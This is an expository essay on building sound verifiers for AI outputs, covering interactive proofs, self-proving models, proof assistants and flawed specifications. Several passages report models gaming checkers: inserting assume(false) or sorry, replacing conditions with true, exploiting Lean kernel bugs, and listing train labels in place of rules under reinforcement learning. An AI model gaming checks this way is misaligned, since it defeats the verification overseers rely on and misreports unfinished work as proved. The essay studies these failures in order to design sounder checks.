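We can imagine that the verifier picks $r_j$ last. The sum on the right is then fixed, and at most one value of $r_j$ can make the total zero. Since $r_j$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it takes that value at most half the time.

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix},$$

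and suppose the prover returns 13 instead of 12 in the last position. The vectors $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ expose the error, while $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ miss it because they multiply the second column by zero. The wrong product therefore survives exactly half of the possible vectors.

The prover must submit $C$ before it has access to $r$. If it could predict that the verifier would use $(1,0)$, it could put anything in the second column of $C$ and still pass the check. A fixed random seed creates the same weakness. The SWE-agent-LM patch that looked for the tests' seeds worked because the tests' "random" inputs were predictable.

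Verifiers can also draw the entries of $r$ from a larger set. Over a finite field $\mathbb{F}$, a number system with finitely many elements, one run accepts a wrong product with probability at most $1/|\mathbb{F}|$. *Maverick* (2026) uses this version in work on running language models on untrusted servers. This check can show that the server did the model's arithmetic correctly, but the model's answer may still be wrong. When the claim is about a matrix times a single vector, the standard test takes as much computation as the multiplication itself.

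### When repetition reduces the error

To lower the error, the verifier repeats the test with a new random vector each time and accepts only if every run passes. After $k$ runs, the probability of accepting a wrong product is at most $2^{-k}$, or one in 1,048,576 for 20 runs. For matrices of size 1,000, 20 runs take about 6% of the multiplications in the full product. *INF 554 Lecture 1* (2014) suggests 100 runs in practice and notes that memory errors caused by cosmic rays are then far more likely than a false acceptance.

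This works because each run uses fresh randomness and the bound of 1/2 applies to every wrong product. But a deterministic learned verifier makes the same mistake in every run.

Sampling a language-model judge at a higher temperature makes its verdicts vary, but nobody has a bound on its error for the worst-case output, and requiring every run to accept reduces completeness. If the judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time in each independent run, it accepts that answer in all 20 runs only 12% of the time. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because it always accepts a correct matrix product.

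Assuming independence is also a problem when people question a model over several rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that its authors' earlier guarantees assumed independent rounds and an idealized verifier. But a person who misunderstands a topic will probably misjudge several rounds in the same direction, so the rounds aren't independent.

### Program checkers

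Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, generalised the idea to other computations. A program checker for a function $f$ receives an input $x$ and a program $P$ that may or may not compute $f$ correctly. The checker can toss coins and can run $P$ on $x$ and on other inputs. It must satisfy two conditions:

- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer on $x$.
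- If $P(x)$ is wrong, the checker reports a bug with high probability.

If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong somewhere else, the checker may give either verdict.

A standard example is a program that decides whether two networks have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one produces the other. Suppose the program outputs that networks $G$ and $H$ differ. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result has the same structure as $G$. If the two networks do differ, a correct program outputs yes exactly when the checker picked $G$. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program's output agrees with the choice only half the time. Repeating the test makes the error as small as required. If the program instead outputs that the networks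 have the same structure, the checker uses it to build the relabelling node by node and then confirms the relabelling directly.

This is the same method as in the interactive proof about squares, with the program under test acting as the prover. The definition treats that program as a fixed function, so its answer to one query cannot depend on earlier queries. A language model that sees the whole conversation can violate this condition, so anyone applying a program checker to it would have to run each query in a fresh session.

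*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) points out that a checker that reruns the program on modified inputs may take longer than the original computation. Instead, the prover can supply a certificate, which is extra data that makes the output easy to check.

### Which problems have sound verifiers

Two results in December 1989 settled which yes-or-no questions have interactive proofs. *Lecture Notes 22* dates the first to the 13th, when Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found interactive proofs for problems that involve counting solutions, and the second to the 26th, when Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which an untrusted prover can convince a verifier that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can decide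 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Given a verifier, a computer can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success by searching the tree of all conversations. The tree is enormous, but the computer only has to store one branch at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. The hard half is that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves, and some questions about whether a hardware design can reach a forbidden state. *iSMC* (2026) describes a working tool for this kind of hardware analysis that backs its results with interactive proofs.

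In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) says the theorem covers "any problem you could dream of solving". That is a fair description of its range, but the theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which a trained model does not have. Later work on doubly-efficient proofs limits the honest prover to polynomial time. Amit and colleagues cite a 2008 construction for problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, in which the verifier's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. They also cite a 2016 construction for any problem solvable in polynomial time with less memory than the input takes up.

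Some systems also assume that a dishonest prover has limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover, from interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. The difference matters when a builder uses the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which removes the interaction by replacing the verifier's random challenge with a hash of the prover's message. A prover can then try many messages in private until one produces a challenge it can pass. An error of $2^{-20}$ is small in a live exchange, but a prover that can test a million wrong matrices offline has a good chance of finding one that passes, so the builder needs far more repetitions of the check.

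### A checker for greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested their approach on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. The prover receives $x_0$ and $x_1$, and sends its answer $y$ together with two whole numbers $z_0$ and $z_1$, which may be negative. The verifier accepts if $y$ divides both inputs and

$$y = z_0x_0 + z_1x_1.$$

The correct answer for 252 and 198 is 18. It divides both numbers, since $252 = 14 \times 18$ and $198 = 11 \times 18$. The prover can send the coefficients 4 and $-5$, because $4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 1008 - 990 = 18$.

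Suppose the prover claims 6. The number 6 also divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so no coefficients give 6. If the prover claims 36, it can satisfy the equation with $8 \times 252 - 10 \times 198 = 36$, but 36 does not divide 198.

The general proof is similar. If a positive $y$ divides both inputs, it cannot be larger than the GCD. The GCD divides $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it also divides $z_0x_0 + z_1x_1 = y$, which means $y$ cannot be smaller than the GCD. The two are therefore equal, and the soundness error is zero. The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

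The word "positive" is necessary because $-18$ also divides both inputs and equals $-4 \times 252 + 5 \times 198$, so a program that ran only the two checks above would accept it. Amit and colleagues take $y$ from 1 to 10,000 in their experiment, but the mathematical fact in their appendix doesn't require $y$ to be positive, so anyone who implements this checker has to add that requirement.

### Self-proving models

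A self-proving model produces an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. Amit and colleagues fix a verifier $V$ with soundness error $s$ and a distribution $\mu$ of problems. The model's verifiability $\beta$ is the probability that $V$ accepts the model's answer to a problem drawn from $\mu$, given the model's replies to $V$'s queries.

Verifiability is an average over problems, whereas soundness holds on every problem. A trained model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, and a classical completeness theorem is no help, because it covers only the honest prover and not a model that imitates it imperfectly. But high verifiability still guarantees the accuracy of at least $\beta - s$ mentioned earlier, because

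$$\beta = \Pr[\text{accepted and correct}] + \Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}] \le \Pr[\text{correct}] + s.$$

A user can measure $\beta$ by running the verifier, without any reference answers.

By the same reasoning, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is at most $s/\beta$. With $s = 2^{-20}$, this is at most about 0.1% even if the problems are so hard that the verifier accepts only one output in a thousand.

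Many tasks have several correct outputs, or outputs that are close enough. For these, Amit and colleagues give a version of the definition that adds a threshold $\lambda$ and a loss function, which measures how far an output is from correct. The verifier must reject every output whose loss exceeds $\lambda$, and the honest prover must be able to get it to accept every output with zero loss. The verifier may accept or reject outputs with a loss between zero and $\lambda$.

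### Training the prover

Transcript Learning, the first of the paper's two training methods, uses recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. For GCDs, a classical procedure called the extended Euclidean algorithm computes both the answer and the coefficients, so it can produce as many records as needed. The model learns to predict the prover's side of each record, one token at a time. If $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th recorded prover token, the update to the parameters $\theta$ is

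$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \Big(\prod_t \alpha_t\Big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \alpha_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product is the probability that the model reproduces the prover's entire side of the conversation. Its average over problems and records is the agreement $A(\theta)$, and the update follows the gradient of $A(\theta)$ on average. The verifier accepts every conversation that matches a record, so $A(\theta)$ is never larger than the model's verifiability, and raising it raises a lower bound on verifiability.

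When nobody has an efficient honest prover, it may still be possible to choose the proof first and construct the problem from it. Amit and colleagues give the example of a prime $p$ together with the prime factors of $p - 1$. Factoring large numbers is hard, but a generator can choose the factors first, say $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$, and then test whether $60 + 1$ is prime, which it is. But the generator then determines which problems appear in training, and the model may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general method.

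The paper proves that Transcript Learning converges under these assumptions:

- The agreement $A(\theta)$ is concave, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.
- The log-probabilities that the model gives to tokens change at a rate of at most $B_{\text{Lip}}$ as the parameters change.
- Some parameter setting of size less than $B_{\text{Norm}}$ has agreement of at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$.
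- The proof system uses at most $C$ tokens in total.

After $4C^2B_{\text{Norm}}^2B_{\text{Lip}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each using a new recorded conversation, the expected verifiability is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ or doubling the length of the proof quadruples the number of steps.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity does not hold for neural networks in general. The third assumption is also strict, because it requires the model to match the records, not just write valid proofs. For 252 and 198, the coefficients $-7$ and 9 also give 18. If each recorded proof were picked at random from two valid ones, no model could match the records more than half the time, even if it never wrote an invalid proof. The extended Euclidean algorithm avoids this problem by always giving the same coefficients. If these assumptions fail, the model may prove fewer answers, but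 soundness is unaffected because it depends only on the verifier.

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the second method, needs no records. The model writes an answer and a proof, the training program runs the verifier, and the parameters change only if the verifier accepts. The expected update equals the gradient of verifiability, but the paper has no convergence theorem for this method. The model must also sometimes succeed at the start, or it never receives a reward. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with Transcript Learning.

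Paradise presents today's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of this method, beginning with the Tülu 3 models in November 2024. Both the method and this implementation work with any program that returns accept or reject, even if it is not sound. Paradise remarks that in practice the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound".

### How many answers the model could prove

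The experiment used a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The researchers tested each version on 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
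| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Because the soundness error is zero, every proved answer is correct. The gap between the last two columns is therefore the share of problems the model answered correctly but could not prove, which was 38.5% with plain Transcript Learning. A user can't tell these answers from wrong ones and has to try again or go without an answer.

Reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, but the single run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. Training with intermediate steps took only 100,000 iterations. In this method, the training records included the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm before the final coefficients. The models could still prove some answers that needed more steps than the records included, which they could not have done by only copying out those steps.

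The Euclidean algorithm already computes GCDs exactly and quickly, but the experiment is useful because it separates a model's ability to answer from its ability to prove the answer. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the original model's, while the share of proved answers ranged from 60% to 96% depending on the training method.

### LLM2Cert and certificates for control systems

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to a problem where the certificate is hard to find. It considers systems that change over time according to known equations, such as a robot under automatic control. The task may be to show that the system returns to rest, or that it never enters an unsafe state. Simulations can cover only finitely many starting points, but a suitable mathematical function can be used to prove the property for every starting point.

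One such function is a barrier certificate. It is zero or positive at every permitted starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing over time wherever it equals zero. A system that starts in a permitted state therefore cannot reach an unsafe one.

In the paper's running example, the state is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around $(2,2)$. A language model proposed a control rule and the barrier

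$$W(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2,$$

which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. This left four conditions to prove: the control rule stays within its limits, $W$ has the right sign on the starting states, $W$ has the right sign on the unsafe states, and $W$ increases everywhere on the circle.

Automatic solvers proved the first three conditions by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists. The fourth condition contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean, which accepted its third attempt. The proof shows that $W$ increases at a rate of at least 0.3 at every point of the circle.

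The soundness argument starts with a Lean proof by Cao and colleagues that the conditions imply the safety or stability property. For each proposed certificate, the system then has to establish every condition exactly as stated. The model can write only the body of a Lean proof and can't change the theorem. The system also checks the conditions on sampled states to discard bad proposals early, but passing that check does not count as evidence.

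LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems in a benchmark. The model's first proposals were enough for 63 of them, and the other 18 required feeding counterexamples and failed proofs back to the model. LLM2Cert found no verified certificate for the remaining 24 systems, but those systems may still be safe.

Five earlier methods together verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but they used their own rules, which sometimes allowed numerical tolerances or left out a region around the origin. Only 11 of the 19 results held when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions, without these allowances. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems.

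Users still have to trust the solvers as well as Lean. The 81 verified systems involved 296 conditions, and solvers proved 253 of them without a Lean proof, so a bug in a solver could let a false certificate through. The guarantee also covers only the equations, so a real robot that does not follow them may still enter an unsafe state.

### PAC verification certifies average accuracy

Interactive proofs can also support claims about a whole model. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification in 2021, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An untrusted learner trains a model $h$, hands it over and answers the verifier's questions. If the verifier accepts, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the model satisfies

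$$\text{error}(h) \le \min_{g \in G} \text{error}(g) + \varepsilon,$$

where $G$ is a chosen class of models and the errors are averages over a distribution of problems. The verifier could estimate the error of $h$ from labelled examples, as in ordinary testing. It is harder to know whether another model in $G$ would have done much better, and the learner's help can save the verifier from having to search for one.

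This guarantee holds even against a dishonest learner, but it covers only average correctness, so it would help Bob no more than a benchmark score does. Amit and colleagues contrast it with their own aim of checking each answer separately. A self-proving model with a verifiability of only 60% would often leave Bob without a usable answer, but he could rely on any answer that the verifier accepted.

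### One checker for each task

Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task. In theory, a model can be trained for a suitable verifier, but Paradise lists as an open problem whether one model could serve a whole class of verifiers, given the verifier as part of its input. Modern language models already switch between tasks, and the model in LLM2Cert handled 81 different systems, so this may be the easier limit to remove.

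The supply of verifiers is the harder limit. Each new task needs an exact definition of a correct output, a kind of evidence that a program can check quickly, and a proof that no false evidence passes. For GCDs, all three fit in a few lines. LLM2Cert covers many systems with a handful of theorems because the systems share the same kinds of certificate. Proof assistants cover any claim that can be stated in their language, but someone still has to write the right statement for each task. For a typical software bug, nobody has written down exactly which programs would count as a fix. For most medical questions, essays and pieces of advice, there is no exact definition of a correct answer, so no checker can be proved sound.

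## Checkers written as code by models, and proofs that they check the right thing

People wrote the checkers for matrix products and GCDs by hand, one task at a time. Language models can write such programs much faster, but someone still has to decide whether to trust them. Testing a checker on labelled outputs shows how often it agrees with the labels. A machine-checked proof can show that it never accepts a wrong output, provided someone has correctly defined "wrong".

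### Choosing checks by their agreement with labels

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates the first approach. It starts from a set of model outputs, each labelled as correct or incorrect. A language model reads examples and writes several small sets of Python functions. Each function checks one property of an output and returns true or false. A final rule, often that every function must return true, gives the verdict.

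The system then tries to improve these sets. In each of 20 rounds, it picks the set with the highest value of

$$\text{F1} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta m + \gamma b.$$

F1 is higher when a set accepts more correct outputs and rejects more wrong ones. The second term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve. Here $t$ counts the attempts on this set, $T$ counts the attempts on all sets, and $m$ is the number of functions. The value of $b$ is 1 if the set gives the right verdict on more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. A language model reads ten wrongly accepted and ten wrongly rejected outputs and diagnoses the loopholes, then a second call writes up to three revised sets. Finally, the system returns the set with the best F1.

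Five models ran this search on outputs from GPT-4.1. The largest gain was 55 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, on a benchmark of multi-step function calls. When GPT-4.1 could call the checks while answering, its accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 34.7% to 51.7%.

The F1 figures come from the same 60 to 300 outputs per benchmark that guided the search and the choice of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Some searches also started from very weak checks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, three of the five began at 38.8, which is what a verifier that rejects everything would score if F1 is averaged over correct and wrong outputs. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the finished checks to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs on the same problems. GPT-5.4's checks for programming scored almost as well as before (78.7 against 79.6), but its checks for function calls scored 49.7, no better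 than the ones it had started from.

The learned functions show why agreement on a sample doesn't prove soundness. The best set for a programming benchmark includes a function that looks for words such as "probably" and "maybe" in the submitted code. The best set for AIME compares the final answer with a reference answer, but its code reads only the first number in the answer text. If the reference is 204, the answer "204 or 205" passes. GPT-4.1 got 38 of the 60 AIME problems wrong, and if none of those 38 outputs contained this kind of answer, the flaw would not have shown up in the search. Even if a checker was written before anyone saw those outputs and made no mistakes on them, its false acceptance rate could be 7.6%.

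The Python code is deterministic, but a language model first extracts the final answer and other fields from each output. A prover that causes this model to extract the wrong values can therefore cause the checker to return the wrong verdict.

Models can also write checkers that are too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the official fix. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper, proposes fuzzing a grader before training starts, by running it on many altered outputs to look for wrong verdicts. Fuzzing can find a loophole before a model learns to use it, but it tries only finitely many outputs, so finding no loophole doesn't prove there are none.

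### Requiring a proof with the code

A developer can instead ask for a checker $V$ together with a proof of

$$\forall x,\ y,\ \pi:\quad V(x,y,\pi)\text{ accepts} \;\Rightarrow\; S(x,y),$$

where $S$ is the specification and $\pi$ is whatever supporting material the prover sends. The GCD checker shows what the proof adds. Suppose a model writes it but leaves out the requirement that $y$ be positive. If all the test cases have positive answers, the code passes every test. A proof attempt fails, because the argument needs $y > 0$ and the code never establishes it.

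The same thing happened in a real checker. Linux lets users run small programs inside the core of the operating system once a verifier has accepted them as safe, and a system called BCF adds a checker for proof certificates that support these safety claims. *Keel* (2026) describes a replacement for that checker with a formal soundness proof. While building it, the researchers could not prove one of the old checker's rules, which turned out to be unsound, and they used it to forge a 13-step certificate. Linux accepted forged certificates with the old checker and rejected them with Keel. The old checker also did not check some kinds of step, which made up 7.2% of the steps in BCF's own evaluation. Valid certificates would never have exposed that problem, since their steps were correct anyway.

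Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how often models can write both a program and its proof, a task they call "vericoding". One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires that the output contain only zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum of the two input values, but it allows any method of addition. For most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the proof tool's error messages after each failure. The tools were Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier; Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and Lean.

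| Tool | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

These results are from September 2025, and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Later work has gone much further. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports a 32-billion-parameter model that, given the code and the specification, proved 83% of a set of small Rust programs and 49% of tasks from real systems software within 100 attempts. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small operating system kernel, down to the bytes of the compiled program. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of kernel code. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs. Most verifiers of model outputs are shorter than xv6,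 so proof length is becoming a weaker reason to go without a proof.

Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote the proof checker Con-leche and proved it consistent, so a model-written verifier with a worst-case guarantee already exists. For most other tasks, the harder problem is writing $S$.

### What Rice's theorem and Kolmogorov complexity rule out

Some arguments seem to show that sound verifiers are impossible in general. The best known rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of the function that a program computes, such as returning 0 on every input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

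To see why for this example, take any program $M$ and write a new program $p$ that, on input $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps and returns 1 if $M$ has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Then $p$ returns 0 on every input exactly when $M$ runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide whether $p$ returns 0 on every input could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

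Certificates don't remove the limit, because in any fixed, sound proof system some correct programs have no proof of correctness. Suppose every program that always returns 0 had a proof of this fact in the system. A computer could then search for a proof and, in parallel, for an input on which the program returns something else. One of the searches would always succeed, so the computer could again decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

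But a sound verifier may reject those programs. A checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a valid Lean proof is sound if Lean is, and it is complete for the programs that come with such a proof. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a checker for single answers such as GCDs, because a computer can decide whether any given answer is correct.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a newer argument. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string $x$, writes $P(x)$ for the claim that the output complies with the policy, and proves that for large enough $n$, no sound formal system can prove any statement of the form

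$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Suppose the system could prove such a statement for arbitrarily large $n$. A program could then go through all proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement for a given $n$, and print its $x$. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus about $\log n$ bits to store $n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. Therefore $K(x) < n$, which contradicts the proved statement.

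Hasan's theorem doesn't support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any complexity bound. The theorem is about proving $P(x)$ and $K(x) > n$ together, but a verifier needs to prove only $P(x)$. Suppose the policy is that the last bit of $x$ must be 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A formal system can prove that each of them complies from its last bit alone, however complex the rest of the string is. It can't prove $K(x) > n$ for complex strings, but no user needs to know that. The conclusion does hold for some policies that no algorithm can decide, but complete verification was already impossible for those.

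Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. The theorem still applies, because its verifier already reads such proofs, but this is a sensible way to get soundness while accepting that some correct outputs will be rejected. Under both results, a developer can still build a sound checker, but there is a limit to how many correct cases it can accept.

### What a proof assistant's kernel guarantees

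A soundness proof for a checker can be trusted only as far as the tool that checked the proof. Lean represents a proof as an expression, and its kernel applies a fixed set of rules to check whether the expression proves the stated theorem. Language models and search programs can produce the expression by any method, because the kernel checks the result. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms that the proof uses.

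A bug in the kernel can be fatal, because a prover that can derive one contradiction can prove any statement. Besides the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three soundness issues that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing with AI and that were fixed in Lean 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction in two separate ways. Models can evidently search for kernel bugs, and rewarding a model for accepted proofs gives it an incentive to find them. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends rechecking proofs with independently written checkers, since a false proof would then have to get past several programs.

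Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The standard three are uncontroversial, but a file can declare new ones, so it can "prove" a claim in one step by declaring it as an axiom. When a program can test whether any single output is correct, consistent axioms are enough to guarantee that a proved soundness theorem for a checker is true. If the theorem were false, the checker would accept some specific wrong output, and Lean could confirm this by calculation. Lean would then have proved both the theorem and its negation, which is impossible if the axioms are consistent.

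The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people care about, or whether accepted lemmas support the main claim. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission with 21 kernel-checked supporting theorems, none of which was a step toward the intended result. That result remained unproved.

The prover must not be able to change what the checker runs. Bursuc and colleagues found models inserting `assume(false)`, which makes every later claim trivially true, or Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Models also replaced the condition on the output with `true` or reused code from the specification. The researchers blocked these tricks by searching for known patterns and not letting models edit the specification. They also prepared for a subtler trick that never occurred, in which a model opens a comment in one block and closes it in a later one, which comments out the specification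 in between.

Such weaknesses have affected published results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Another command, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and accepts the result, so users must trust the whole compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a tool called comparator, which permits only a conservative set of axioms and rejects `native_decide`. They warn that it would have missed some problems of this kind, including the bug in the older Lean versions.

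### Accepting 175,187 files without reading them

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little a person has to read when these conditions hold. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the proof independently of its author. Its 175,187 source files took 52 hours to compile on a machine with 20 processor cores. Schiller didn't try to follow the mathematics. The statement is short:

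$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\ \ s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\ \ s \neq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The definitions of the statement and of the zeta function $\zeta$ come from Mathlib, so the files could not redefine them unnoticed. Schiller also searched every file for words that could signal a way around the kernel, such as `sorry` and `axiom`, read each match, and found no bypass.

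The rebuild was a response to a critique by Nielsen, who had found that one of the proof's conditions has a geometric name but is defined as "true". Nielsen concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A proof of $5 = 2+3$ could first combine that fact with a trivial one and then use only the arithmetic. The trivial part would be pointless, but the result would still be proved. Schiller's programs traced all 1,478,219 definitions and theorems that the Riemann proof mentions, directly or indirectly, and found no step that extracts information from the trivial condition.

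Schiller had to trust Mathlib's precompiled files and Lean itself. The proof specifies Lean 4.33.1, which predates the version that fixed the three soundness issues, so it matters that independent checkers such as con-leche accepted the proof.

A user could accept a very long model-written checker in the same way, by reading only its specification. But that specification may be less trustworthy than the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because it may be only a day old and a model may have written it. Mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and experts had already vetted its formal statement.

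### When the specification misses the intention

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a specification that is too weak. The task is to write a program that returns true if a list was sorted and then rotated, as in 3, 4, 1, 2, and false otherwise. A draft specification required only that if the program returns true, the list has this property. If we think of the program as a checker of lists, this specification requires soundness but not completeness, so a program that always returns false satisfies it.

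Feng and colleagues catch this mistake with random tests of the specification. For each example, their system checks that the input is permitted, that the expected output satisfies the specification, and that no other output does. For the list 1, 2, 3, it finds that both true and false satisfy the draft specification, so the draft is too weak. Similar tests found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues inspected some successful programs by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones.

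*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could write specifications in Rocq, another proof assistant, for 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that it permits the correct output in every test case, and could not prove that it permits any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the problems, and the worst for 1%.

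These figures probably understate the models' ability, because a good specification counts as a failure if the proofs are too hard to find. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemini expert-written specifications, it completed the proofs for the correct outputs on only 30% of problems. The best model's specifications may therefore be nearly as good as the experts', but the method can't establish this for the roughly 70% of problems where the proofs fail.

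A specification can also be exact and consistent but describe the wrong task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model is given descriptions of several trains' cars, along with each train's label, eastbound or westbound. The model must propose a general rule for the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if every label is correct, so a model can pass by just listing the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

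Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, did this. Some wrote the list in the form of a rule that named individual cars, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did it. GPT-5-mini used such shortcuts 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. To test whether the checker caused the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, and the copy trained against this checker learned the shortcut.

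The checker had no bug. One could prove it sound against the specification "the rule gives every listed train its correct label", and the lists of answers would still pass. The other copy trained against a stricter checker that renames all the trains and cars before applying the rule. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule, and this copy learned no such shortcut. Even the stricter specification isn't quite the intended one, because a rule that describes every car of each eastbound train in full detail, without using names, would pass and still explain nothing.

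Formal mathematics has the same problem, even though a kernel checks every proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, Lean certified a fault, such as a false theorem or contradictory conditions. The versions overlap, and half of the certified faults are uses of axioms in one benchmark, so these counts are not an error rate. Many warnings concern Lean's default values. Lean gives every operation a result for every input, so $2/0 = 0$, and $2-3 = 0$ for natural numbers. As a result, a formula that looks right can mean something else.

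Such faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 unprovable statements and on corrected versions of them. The models solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores because they are easier to prove. In the extreme case, a statement's conditions contradict each other, so anything can be proved from them.

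A language model that compares the formal statement with the original can miss contradictory conditions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A translation back into ordinary language looked faithful, but the statement's conditions contradicted each other, so no zeros could satisfy them. To detect this problem, the paper replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the conditions are probably contradictory.

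That test can't detect a statement that is consistent but too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved number 124 in a well-known list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

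## Learning a verifier from examples with a proof of soundness

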